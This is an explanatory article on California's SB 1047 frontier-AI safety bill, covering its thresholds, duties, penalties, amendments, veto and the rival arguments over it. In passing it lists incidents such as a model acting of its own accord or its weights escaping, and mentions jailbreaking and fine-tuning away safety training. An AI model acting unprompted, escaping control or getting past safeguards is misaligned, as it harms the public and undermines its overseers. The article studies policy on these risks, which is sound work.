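# California's SB 1047 and the predicted harms of AI safety law

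## What SB 1047 required and how it changed before the veto

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it, and both houses of the Legislature passed it that August. Opponents warned that it would expose developers to criminal charges, burden startups, end the open release of models and drive AI companies out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and exactly a year later signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Because SB 1047 never took effect, it can be studied only through its twelve printed versions and the many predictions made about it.

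### Compute, fine-tuning and open weights

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time while computers work through an enormous quantity of text, images or other data. The total amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Legislators who want to single out the most powerful models have used training compute because, although it is only a rough proxy for danger, a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet measure what the finished model will be able to do.

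A finished model can be fine-tuned, which means training it further on additional data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts, but someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Who can do this depends on who holds the weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models (usually called "open source" by both sides of the SB 1047 debate), which anyone can download, run and change. A developer cannot recall weights once they are public, so any law that imposes safety duties beyond release has to specify how far the original developer is responsible for what others do with their copies.

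### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists ten amended versions, five from the Senate (March 20, April 8, April 16, April 30 and May 16) and five from the Assembly (June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22).

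The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. Slightly different counts circulate because press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the Assembly vote as 49–15 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the final Senate vote as 29–9 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The California State Assembly's official *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists by name 48 members in favor and 16 against. For the final Senate vote, FastDemocracy and Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, both give 30–9.

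Opposition inside the Legislature grew. Three Senate committees approved the bill in the spring with no votes against, and only one senator opposed it in May. The Assembly's committees approved it 8–0 in June, 9–1 in early July and 11–3 in mid-August. Nine senators then voted against the amended bill, although it was milder in most respects than the May version. The amendments don't easily explain the growing opposition, and the public campaign against the bill is a more likely cause.

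The bill reached Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it twenty days later. In a line of the veto message quoted in IAPP's *Last minute legislative decisions shape California's AI privacy regimes* (2024), he objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

### Which models and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled version sent to the governor, placed duties on the developer of a "covered model". Until January 1, 2027, a newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the developer reasonably assessed the cost of that computing power at more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training began. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered, with the fine-tuner as its developer, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations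 and cost more than $10 million.

From 2027, California's existing Government Operations Agency would have reset both compute figures each year. It could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. If the agency had missed its deadline, the original compute figures would have stayed in force.

Some duties also applied to copies of the model, which the bill called "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. Copies fine-tuned with compute below the threshold were supposed to count too, but the enrolled clause seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covers such a copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which leaves out the cheap fine-tuning that most people do. The June version had no dollar figure in that clause.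 Wiener's August amendments added a $10 million floor to the bill to protect small fine-tuners, and probably put it in this clause by mistake.

Everything in the bill turned on the risk of a "critical harm", which meant any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
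- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or provides precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct results in death, great bodily injury or loss of property and would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human had done it;
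- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill never defined "mass casualties", and the last item is open-ended, so a court would have had to decide some borderline cases. The exclusions narrowed the definition. A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also did not count if the covered model was one component of a larger piece of software and did not materially contribute to the harm, or if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled the harm.

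Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained how two of these were meant to work in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. If a malicious actor modified a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch, ordinary tort law would not treat the original developer as having enabled the harm, and the amended bill kept that rule. Information counted as public only if an ordinary person, not just a specialist, could access it. If a model combined obscure virology papers into a usable weapon, the developer could not defend itself by showing that each paper was already in a library.

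### Duties before training

Before training began, a developer had to have reasonable cybersecurity to prevent theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model. The protection had to be proportionate to the risk and take into account sophisticated, well-funded attackers. The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

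The bill's main requirement was a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for risks of critical harm, how those tests accounted for later changes to the model, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and under what conditions the developer would order a full shutdown. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol and review it every year.

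SB 1047 required a developer to publish its safety and security protocol and send a copy to the attorney general. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the attorney general could demand the unredacted version. If the developer made a material change to the protocol, it had to publish the updated version within 30 days.

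The bill left most of the protocol's content to the developer. It listed no particular tests and set no pass mark. The protocol had to describe protections that, if they worked, would amount to "reasonable care" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, meaning what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. Developers also had to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but did not have to follow either.

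### Duties before and after release

The bill also set duties that a developer had to meet before releasing a covered model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. These duties would therefore have covered models used only on a company's internal projects. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them. It had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make sure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

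The bill required developers to have an independent auditor examine their compliance every year from January 1, 2026, with access to unredacted material. The developer then had to publish the auditor's report, again with limited redactions. The state's binding rules for auditors were not due until January 1, 2027, so the first round of audits might have followed only "best practices".

The bill required developers to send the attorney general a separate statement of compliance each year, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first was due within 30 days of the model's first use or release. The statement had to include estimates of the nature and size of the critical harms the model might cause and of the risk that the company's own protocol would prove insufficient. Earlier versions required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but the August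 amendments removed that requirement.

Safety incidents ran on a much shorter clock. A developer had 72 hours to report one to the attorney general, counting from when it learned of the incident or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Nobody had to be hurt for an event to qualify, but it had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and it had to do so in one of these ways:

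- the model engaged in behavior of its own accord, without a user's request;
- someone stole, leaked, misused or gained unauthorized access to the weights, or the weights escaped;
- a technical or administrative control suffered a critical failure;
- someone made unauthorized use of the model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

### Whistleblowers, cloud providers and the state

Developers could not stop employees from taking concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, or punish them for doing so. This protection extended to contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on critical-harm risks. It also applied to warnings about models too small to be covered models, and to warnings about an employer that was breaking no law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers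 also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters, meaning linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of the minimum size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's training or models.

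The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance. The seats included one for the open-source community and one for the AI industry, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The last part of the bill was a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which depended on the Legislature funding it in a later budget.

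### What a violation would have cost

Enforcement belonged to the attorney general, who could bring a civil action. Employees had a limited route of their own to court over retaliation.

The California Legislature tied a developer's fine to the cost of the computing power that trained the model, at average cloud prices at the time of training. If C is that cost, the most a court could impose was

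- 0.10 × C for a first violation;
- 0.30 × C for any later violation.

For a model with $200 million of training compute, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The calculation excluded salaries, data and research costs.

The bill allowed these fines only where the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety, and only for events from January 1, 2026 onward. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so a violation that injured one person would have been enough. A developer that failed to publish its protocol but endangered nobody by doing so would have owed no fine under this clause.

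The enrolled bill required harm or imminent danger for fines, but not for the attorney general's other remedies, which included injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it), damages and punitive damages. Calvin said existing California law already reserves injunctions for conduct that threatens irreparable injury, so the bar would have been "high but reachable". The enrolled text does not support the claim Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, made to its readers that after the August amendments the attorney general could sue only for an injunction, and only after a catastrophe.

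Cloud providers faced smaller penalties, which applied even if a violation caused no harm. The fines were up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations. Auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly faced the same fines.

A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. A developer could not have used contracts to shift liability to customers, and a court could have disregarded a corporate structure created to avoid liability.

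### What changed between versions

The spring version of the bill differed from the enrolled text in several ways. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzes the March 20 text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) describes the bill as of June 18, with that committee's own changes. The comparison below uses both documents and the enrolled text.

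| Provision | Earlier version | Enrolled version | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety determination and exemption | March: a developer that could rule out hazardous capabilities before training escaped most duties | No exemption; the duties apply to every covered model | Assembly privacy committee, in June |
| Cost floor | March: more than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance, at any cost | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Committee summaries name no one; in place by June 18 |
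| Standard of care | June: "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" | Wiener's August amendments; Calvin names no one |
| Frontier Model Division | March and June: a new state office to review certifications and issue guidance | Removed; main tasks go to the Government Operations Agency | Stakeholders worried about overhead, according to Calvin |
| Fines before harm | March and June: fines without a harm requirement | Fines only after harm or with imminent risk | Stakeholders worried about premature enforcement, according to Calvin; Anthropic, according to Consumer Watchdog |

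The safety determination shows how much the bill's structure changed. In March, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and for later modification by outside experts. It had to certify the answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not give that assurance had to apply the full set of safeguards, and it could not begin training if an unreasonable risk remained. Later versions called the exemption for developers that could give the assurance a "limited duty exemption". The Assembly privacy committee removed it, and Wiener accepted the change on June 18, according to the hearing transcript at CalMatters, a California news organization. Companies lost a way to avoid the safeguards, but they no longer had to swear to the safety of a model that did not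 yet exist. By June, the ban on starting a risky training run had also been removed.

The "similar performance" clause, which was also gone by June, mattered for smaller companies. Under the March text, a model that was cheap to train would have been a covered model if it matched a 10^26-operation model on common benchmarks. As training methods improved, more of these cheaper models could have qualified.

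According to the committees' accounts of the March and June texts, injunctions, damages and orders to delete or shut down a model were available only in response to harm or imminent risk, while fines had no such limit. The August amendments applied that limit to fines and removed it from injunctions. The earlier versions also based fines on the full cost of developing the model, excluding labor, while the enrolled bill counted only the cost of computing power.

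Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the only company the sources link to a particular change, and the link is second-hand. Consumer Watchdog, citing TechCrunch, wrote that the August amendments adopted several of Anthropic's recommendations, including looser legal liability. Calvin credits "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders" in general. Calvin's employer sponsored the bill and had reason to present each concession as thoughtful, though the main changes Calvin lists do appear in the enrolled text. One of them dropped a requirement that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices, which both startups and larger companies had criticized.

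Some amendments made the bill stricter, so the common description of them as a steady retreat is only partly right. The March version called for audits "as appropriate". In June the Assembly privacy committee required outside audits from 2028, and the enrolled version moved the date up to 2026. Also in August, with the Frontier Model Division gone from the bill, developers were required to publish redacted protocols and audit reports instead of filing them with a state office. Overall, the amendments removed early punishment and a dedicated regulator, and required more disclosure in return.

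### How to test a warning about a law that never took effect

In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection complained that the bill had generated "misconception" and listed things it did not do, such as set up a licensing system for AI. That list answers only warnings about provisions the bill did not contain. To judge the other predictions, it helps to ask whether the clause each depends on existed, and in which version; whether it would have reached the people named, given the definitions and thresholds; and whether those people would have reacted as predicted. The date of a prediction matters to the first question, because a critic who objected in April to the March text may have been right about a provision that was gone by August. Anyone writing after August 22 had access to the final definitions. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions*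 (2024) shows the same definitions in that day's text and the enrolled one. Reading the bill will usually settle the first two questions. The only evidence on whether a company would have left the state or stopped publishing its weights is what companies have done since, mostly under SB 53, a weaker law with different duties. That evidence can make a prediction look more or less likely, but it can't prove or disprove it.

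## The opponents' case: regulate uses, not developers

Many opponents of SB 1047 argued that the law should target people who misuse AI, not the companies that build it. Some opponents wanted developers to have no liability at all, some proposed amendments, and others thought Congress, rather than California, should regulate the largest models. Most of their letters date from June to early September 2024, so in some of them opponents criticized clauses that had been removed by the time Newsom received the bill.

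### Who opposed the bill and what they wanted

Venture investors ran the most public campaign. Andreessen Horowitz had investments in nearly 100 AI companies. It launched a website with a form letter for voters to send to legislators, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Anjney Midha (2024), one of its partners, asked for "zero liability at the model layer" and wanted the government to pursue malicious users and fund defensive uses of AI instead. Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, organized a letter signed by roughly 140 AI startups. Y Combinator wanted responsibility for misuse to rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. NVCA (2024), the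 venture capital trade association, wanted the state to focus on specific high-risk applications.

Academics and open-source groups made most of the intellectual case against the bill. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, wrote against it in June, July and August. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng (2024) listed measures he would welcome, including a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, standard watermarks for AI-generated content and more money for safety research. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) wanted public investment in academic AI and offered to help Wiener write a different law. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked in June whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry" (quoted in The Nation,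 2024).

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that build on open models, made the most detailed requests. Its *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* asked legislators to regulate applications instead. Failing that, the group wanted an exemption that open-source developers could realistically use, duties limited to models still under the developer's control, and open-source exceptions throughout the bill. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was milder in its criticism. Its researcher Yacine Jernite told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that the aim of making developers more accountable matched the company's own positions. Jernite objected that the drafters had pictured only large companies, when charities, public bodies and coalitions of researchers also train models.

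Some of the academics had business interests too. Ng ran an investment firm, AI Fund, and Li's startup World Labs had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. These interests are a reason to check their claims against the bill's text, but they don't make the claims wrong.

Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Meta warned that it would discourage the release of open models like Llama. Both letters appear in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, OpenAI (2024) asked for the federal government to regulate frontier models (the most advanced ones) and for the states to confine themselves to matters such as hiring bias, deepfakes and the building of data centers.

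The opponents in Congress were all California Democrats. Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 asking the Legislature to set the bill aside for further study. On August 15, eight members, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto it (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, 2024). Nancy Pelosi then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" in a statement (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024). After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that the bill had improved but still should not pass. They liked its whistleblower protections, public computing cluster and new disclosure rules.

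Business associations also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Newsom on September 6 on behalf of a coalition of fourteen groups. It said it would support an executive order, or a bill the following year, perhaps built on federal safety standards.

### The argument for regulating uses

Ng gave the clearest version of the argument, using an electric motor as the example. In Ng (2024), *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad*, and again in TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), he pointed out that the same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. His argument runs roughly as follows:

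1. A general-purpose model, like a motor, has countless uses, and far more of them are good than bad.
2. Its maker can neither foresee all of them nor control what customers do.
3. If the law holds the maker responsible for bad uses, the maker will build weaker models or none.
4. Society then loses the good uses, while the bad ones were already illegal.
5. Legislators should therefore regulate blenders and bombs, and leave motors alone.

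Other opponents supported individual steps of this argument. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) cited federal statutes that already make it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction, develop bioweapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The California Chamber of Commerce questioned how much control developers have, describing a hypothetical third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that the bill was like banning the production of raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them.

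For the second step, Li argued that no developer can "predict every possible use of their model". This is true, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported SB 1047, replied that the bill did not require such predictions. Developers had to consider a short list of catastrophes and take reasonable precautions against them. A company can test whether its chatbot gives useful help with making a nerve agent without foreseeing every other use.

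Ng gave a better reason for doubting that developers could comply. There was no known defense against fine-tuning that strips out a model's safety training, and users could "jailbreak" even closed models by phrasing requests in ways that got around the safeguards. So a developer might foresee a harm and still have no reliable way to prevent it except withholding the model. This objection applies to the bill's final text as much as to the early versions, and is most serious for open-weight models, because their developers cannot patch copies that are already public.

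The Chamber of Commerce overstated developers' liability under the bill when it compared the bill to a law that makes engine designers "automatically liable" for whatever others build with their engines. The enrolled text required the attorney general to show that the developer had breached one of its own duties, and a developer that took reasonable care had not breached them. Supporters added that ordinary negligence law already applies to an engine maker whose careless design contributes to a crash.

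The motor analogy also fails for the harms the bill was about. When a motor injures someone, it is usually part of a product such as a blender, and the law can regulate the company that made the blender. If someone uses a chatbot to design a pathogen, there may be no company between the developer and the criminal. Criminal law can punish the criminal, but only afterwards, and the threat of prison does little to deter someone who is willing to die in the attack.

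Lofgren and Eshoo's answer was federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons. These would work regardless of which model the attacker had used or where its developer was based. This was probably the opposition's strongest practical alternative, but it does not help with cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

Li and Lofgren also complained that the bill ignored harms already happening, such as bias and deepfakes. In an August 11 reply to Lofgren, Wiener (2024) listed separate California bills on discrimination, deepfakes and election misinformation, and said that about 30 AI bills were still moving through the Legislature. He added that several of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed some or all of those bills too. A lawyer interviewed by Roll Call counted 17 AI laws that Newsom signed that year. California was already regulating uses, and SB 1047 would have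 added to that regulation. Newsom still made much the same point about uses in his veto message as Ng had.

### Who would bear the cost of compliance

Many opponents also argued that the bill would help the largest companies by hurting everyone else. A protocol, an audit and lawyers cost about the same for a large developer as for a much larger one. a16z wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must pay outside counsel, and Midha called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation".

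Opponents are right that a fixed compliance cost per model weighs most heavily on the smallest developer covered. But the bill limited that burden by covering newly trained models only if their computing power cost more than $100 million. If compliance had cost $2 million per model, an invented figure, it would have added less than 2 percent to the cost of computing power. That might have been a minor burden for the smallest covered developer, but it wouldn't have protected Google from competition.

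Opponents also disagreed about whom the bill would favor. Lofgren and Eshoo feared that if only a few firms had to comply, those firms would gain influence over the regulator. In a June coalition letter, the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) worried about nearly the opposite, that because computing gets cheaper quickly, a company that trained an expensive model would stay regulated while a rival that trained an equal one six months later might not be. In TIME, Ng wrote that some makers of proprietary models had lobbied for regulation to "kneecap" open-source competitors. That may be true of AI regulation in general, but it fits SB 1047 badly, because Google and OpenAI both sold proprietary models and both opposed the bill.

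### Vague standards and missing tests

Even a developer who accepted the need for some law could object that SB 1047 didn't explain how to obey it. a16z complained that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence relied on undefined words such as "outputs" and "influence". It also found almost no guidance on "reasonable assurance", the standard in the July text, except that it did not mean certainty. Y Combinator thought courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm.

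Wiener had already defended the definition in his July 1 letter to both firms, to which a16z was replying. He said it followed the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and that legislators had worked with European officials to match it to the EU's AI Act (Wiener, 2024). The worry about search engines was baseless because the compute and cost thresholds excluded ordinary software, however broadly a court read "artificial intelligence". a16z had a point about "reasonable assurance", and within three weeks of its letter the amended bill used "reasonable care", a standard courts apply all the time.

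Developers still faced uncertainty even though the bill's wording was familiar. Ng had already described in July how a team could release a model with safeguards it honestly considered reasonable, and how a prosecutor could persuade a jury years later, after opinion about AI had shifted, that they weren't. Doctors and carmakers face the same risk, but they have decades of cases to guide them, and the first AI developers to reach court would have had none. The California Chamber of Commerce went further and asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if some possibility of critical harm remained. The enrolled text prohibited release only if the risk was "unreasonable", so some risk was acceptable, but it did not specify how much.

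Other complaints about vagueness were weaker. The Chamber of Commerce said that "critical harms" still included automated phishing campaigns, but a phishing campaign would have counted only if it did catastrophic damage. NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups wrote to Newsom that the "average market price" used in the cost threshold is hard to determine because cloud providers negotiate prices individually. That is a fair objection, but the bill asked only for the developer's reasonable assessment, and the difficulty would have mattered only for models near the $100 million threshold.

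The lack of agreed safety tests was a more serious problem. Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that nobody yet had standard evaluations to show whether a system could cause a critical harm. a16z made the same point about auditors, who would have had no common benchmark. Replying for Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, Sunny Gandhi wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that leading labs had already promised the White House to do this kind of testing. He also corrected Lofgren's claim that developers would have to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that did not yet exist. The agency had published detailed guidance in July, and the bill did not require developers to follow it.

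Gandhi was right about what the bill required. But the July document was only a draft, as Wiener acknowledged, and a promise to run tests doesn't show that the tests work. Wiener's main reply was that a legislature waiting for complete standards will never act. That is a decent argument for requiring tests and publishing the results, but a less convincing one for the audits, which were due to begin a year before the state had to finish its rules for auditors.

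### The Constitution and Congress

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long inferred from this that a state may not burden that trade too heavily. Under the test that a16z invoked, a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. The firm called the benefits "essentially nil" because the worst harms were already crimes. It also argued that a state can regulate only within its borders, and that the bill was not limited to developers doing business in California.

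Wiener had said in July that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, as the state's privacy law does. No court ruled on the question, but a16z's position looks hard to defend. It cited a 2023 Supreme Court case in which most of the justices preserved the balancing test, but California won that case and kept its ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which live in other states. The firm also argued both that the bill would burden the whole country's AI industry and that developers could escape it by moving away. Lawyers often make conflicting arguments in case one fails, but a court could not have accepted both of these in full.

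The trade group Chamber of Progress also objected on free-speech grounds. Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that because computer code can count as speech, the bill was a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. The Supreme Court cases it cited concern indecent material online and violent video games, so they don't settle how a court would treat a safety duty on a model's weights.

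OpenAI called for federal action, arguing that the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is a matter of national security, that the people who understand it work for federal agencies, and that states would compete for the same few specialists. Lofgren and Eshoo's objection is harder to dismiss because they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal override. They thought the state should defer to the federal government here, arguing that a California law would not stop someone in another state from publishing a dangerous model that Californians could then download.

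Wiener replied that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". Gandhi added that Congress could override the bill whenever it chose. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* reported Wiener's complaint that OpenAI's letter failed to "criticise a single provision". This is nearly true, since OpenAI named the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models only to say that a state should not be in charge of them.

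The argument that SB 1047 would duplicate federal efforts has weakened in one respect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made this argument in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), and OpenAI cited Biden's executive order as one of those efforts. Wiener had warned that the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. After Newsom vetoed the bill, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the members of Congress who had asked for the veto, urging them to pass national versions of the provisions they had said they liked (Chris MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

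### Competition with China

On its campaign website, a16z claimed that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development". Lofgren and Eshoo were more cautious, saying that the United States was ahead but could lose its lead if it damaged innovation at home. Supporters replied that the bill would protect that lead. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, praised the bill's cybersecurity requirements because, he told The Digital Insider, an adversary's theft of a powerful model would endanger everyone.

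Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the software company Databricks, made the only prediction precise enough to check. In August 2024 he told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six open models were already Chinese on a ranking he had helped design. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, but Newsom had vetoed the bill, so it could not have been the cause. SB 1047 might still have widened the gap if it had become law.

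### The four warnings

Four predictions recur across the opposition's letters and interviews. Each of these was aimed at a particular version of the bill:

- **Criminal charges:** Y Combinator wrote, in a letter that *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported on June 21, 2024, just as the June 20 version replaced that of June 5, that "AI software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse".
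- **Startups burdened:** a16z wrote on August 2, 2024, with the July 3 version in print, that anyone with access to a covered model who "modifies it in any way will be subject to the law", startups included.
- **Open release ended:** Lofgren wrote on August 7, 2024, also with the July 3 version in print, that developers' "natural response" to liability for downstream misuse "will be to stop releasing open-source models".
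- **Companies leaving:** Midha said in an interview published on June 19, 2024, with the June 5 version in print, that "most startups will simply have to relocate to more AI-friendly states or countries".

In his July letter, Wiener called the claims about jail, open source and relocation false. The August amendments then removed the perjury clause, and Ng conceded in TIME that such changes had made the bill "less bad". Opponents repeated the other three warnings about the amended bill. OpenAI predicted on August 21 that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state, and the California Chamber of Commerce told Newsom in September that the final version would still hurt startups and prevent developers from releasing large open models.

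## The supporters' case: modest duties on a few large companies

Supporters of SB 1047 thought that even a small chance of an AI catastrophe justified modest precautions, and that the largest companies had already promised to take most of them. The best-known supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with LeCun. Unions, Hollywood actors and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies also backed the bill, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. No large technology company had publicly supported the bill when Transformer checked that summer.

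### Small risks and cheap precautions

On August 7, 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing. In a statement in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), employees of the AI companies said it was "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test whether their strongest models could cause severe harm.

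This is an argument about expected costs. If precautions cost *c*, a catastrophe would do damage *L*, and the precautions lower its probability by *r*, they are worth taking when

*r* × *L* > *c*.

The bill's minimum for a cyberattack without mass casualties is $500 million of damage. At the invented compliance cost of $2 million per model used earlier, the precautions would pay for themselves if they lowered the probability of such an attack by 0.4 percentage points. For a pandemic that does $1 trillion of damage, a reduction of one in 500,000 would be enough.

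Supporters wrote a lot about how likely a catastrophe was, but little about how much the bill would have reduced that likelihood, which the formula depends on. If the tests miss the danger, or a developer beyond California's reach releases an equally dangerous model, *r* could be close to zero even if the risk is high. The formula also has to count the loss of useful models that developers delay or withhold, which was Ng's main objection. So the argument works only if compliance burdens developers little and the tests work at least some of the time.

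Bengio and colleagues also replied to investors who dismissed the risks as science fiction. In that case, they wrote, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But developers would have had reason to object even if the risk was zero, because SB 1047 did more than punish catastrophes. They would still have had to pay for the protocols, audits and annual statements it required.

The same letter compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which became safe through deliberate effort by industry and government. Aircraft regulators, though, have decades of experience with what makes planes crash, and nobody had that for AI. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote that detailed rules often work in mature industries such as aerospace and might suit AI in two or three years. SB 1047 mostly avoided such rules. Supporters called it "light touch" because it had no licensing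 scheme, let companies assess their own risks, and did not impose strict liability, which would have made developers pay for a catastrophe even if they had been careful.

### Turning promises into law

Leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies also committed to publish plans for managing severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such plans, under which they test each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. SB 1047 would have required a similar document, called a safety and security protocol, and Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies commitments" the largest companies had made.

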